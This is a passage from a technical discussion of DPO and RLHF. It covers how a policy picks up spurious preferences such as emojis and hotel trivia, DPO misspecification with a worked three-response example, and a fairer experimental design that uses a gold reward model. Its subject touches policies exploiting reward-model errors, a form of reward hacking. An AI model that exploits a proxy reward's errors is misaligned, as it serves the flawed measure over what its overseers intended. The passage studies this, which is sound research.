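The ties change only the preference data, so the improvement is good evidence that the model had learned to rely on emojis and hotel trivia directly from the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. But the tests measure which of two given options the model favours, so a policy could do badly on them without adding many emojis to its own answers.

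DPO and RLHF can also produce different policies from the same labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, and adjusting it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, or the reverse. When 50 of 60 comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes the first more likely because it is better than the third. The policy then ranks the second response last, although it is the best. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO correctly makes the second response more likely.

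A separate reward model could score each response individually and rank the responses correctly in both cases. Reinforcement learning on those scores would favour the second response. When the policy cannot represent the ideal answer exactly, DPO's result depends on how often each pair appears in the data. A difference between the two methods could therefore come from this sensitivity rather than from a fault in the reward model.

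Removing the reward model usually changes the training data as well. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains, DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, while PPO learns from responses that the policy generates during training. If a behaviour becomes more common only under PPO, the cause may be the reward model's errors on new kinds of response, or the repeated sampling and reinforcement alone.

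For a fairer comparison, both policies should start from the same network and learn from fresh responses to the same prompts. A reward model would judge one policy's responses, and people would judge the other's. The researchers should compare the policies at the same KL divergence from the base policy, because the one that has moved further may show more of a habit for that reason alone. Human judgements throughout training would be expensive, but a fixed "gold" reward model could replace them, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The first policy would then train on a proxy fitted to the gold model's labels and the second directly on the gold model's judgements, so any consistent difference between them would come from the proxy's errors.
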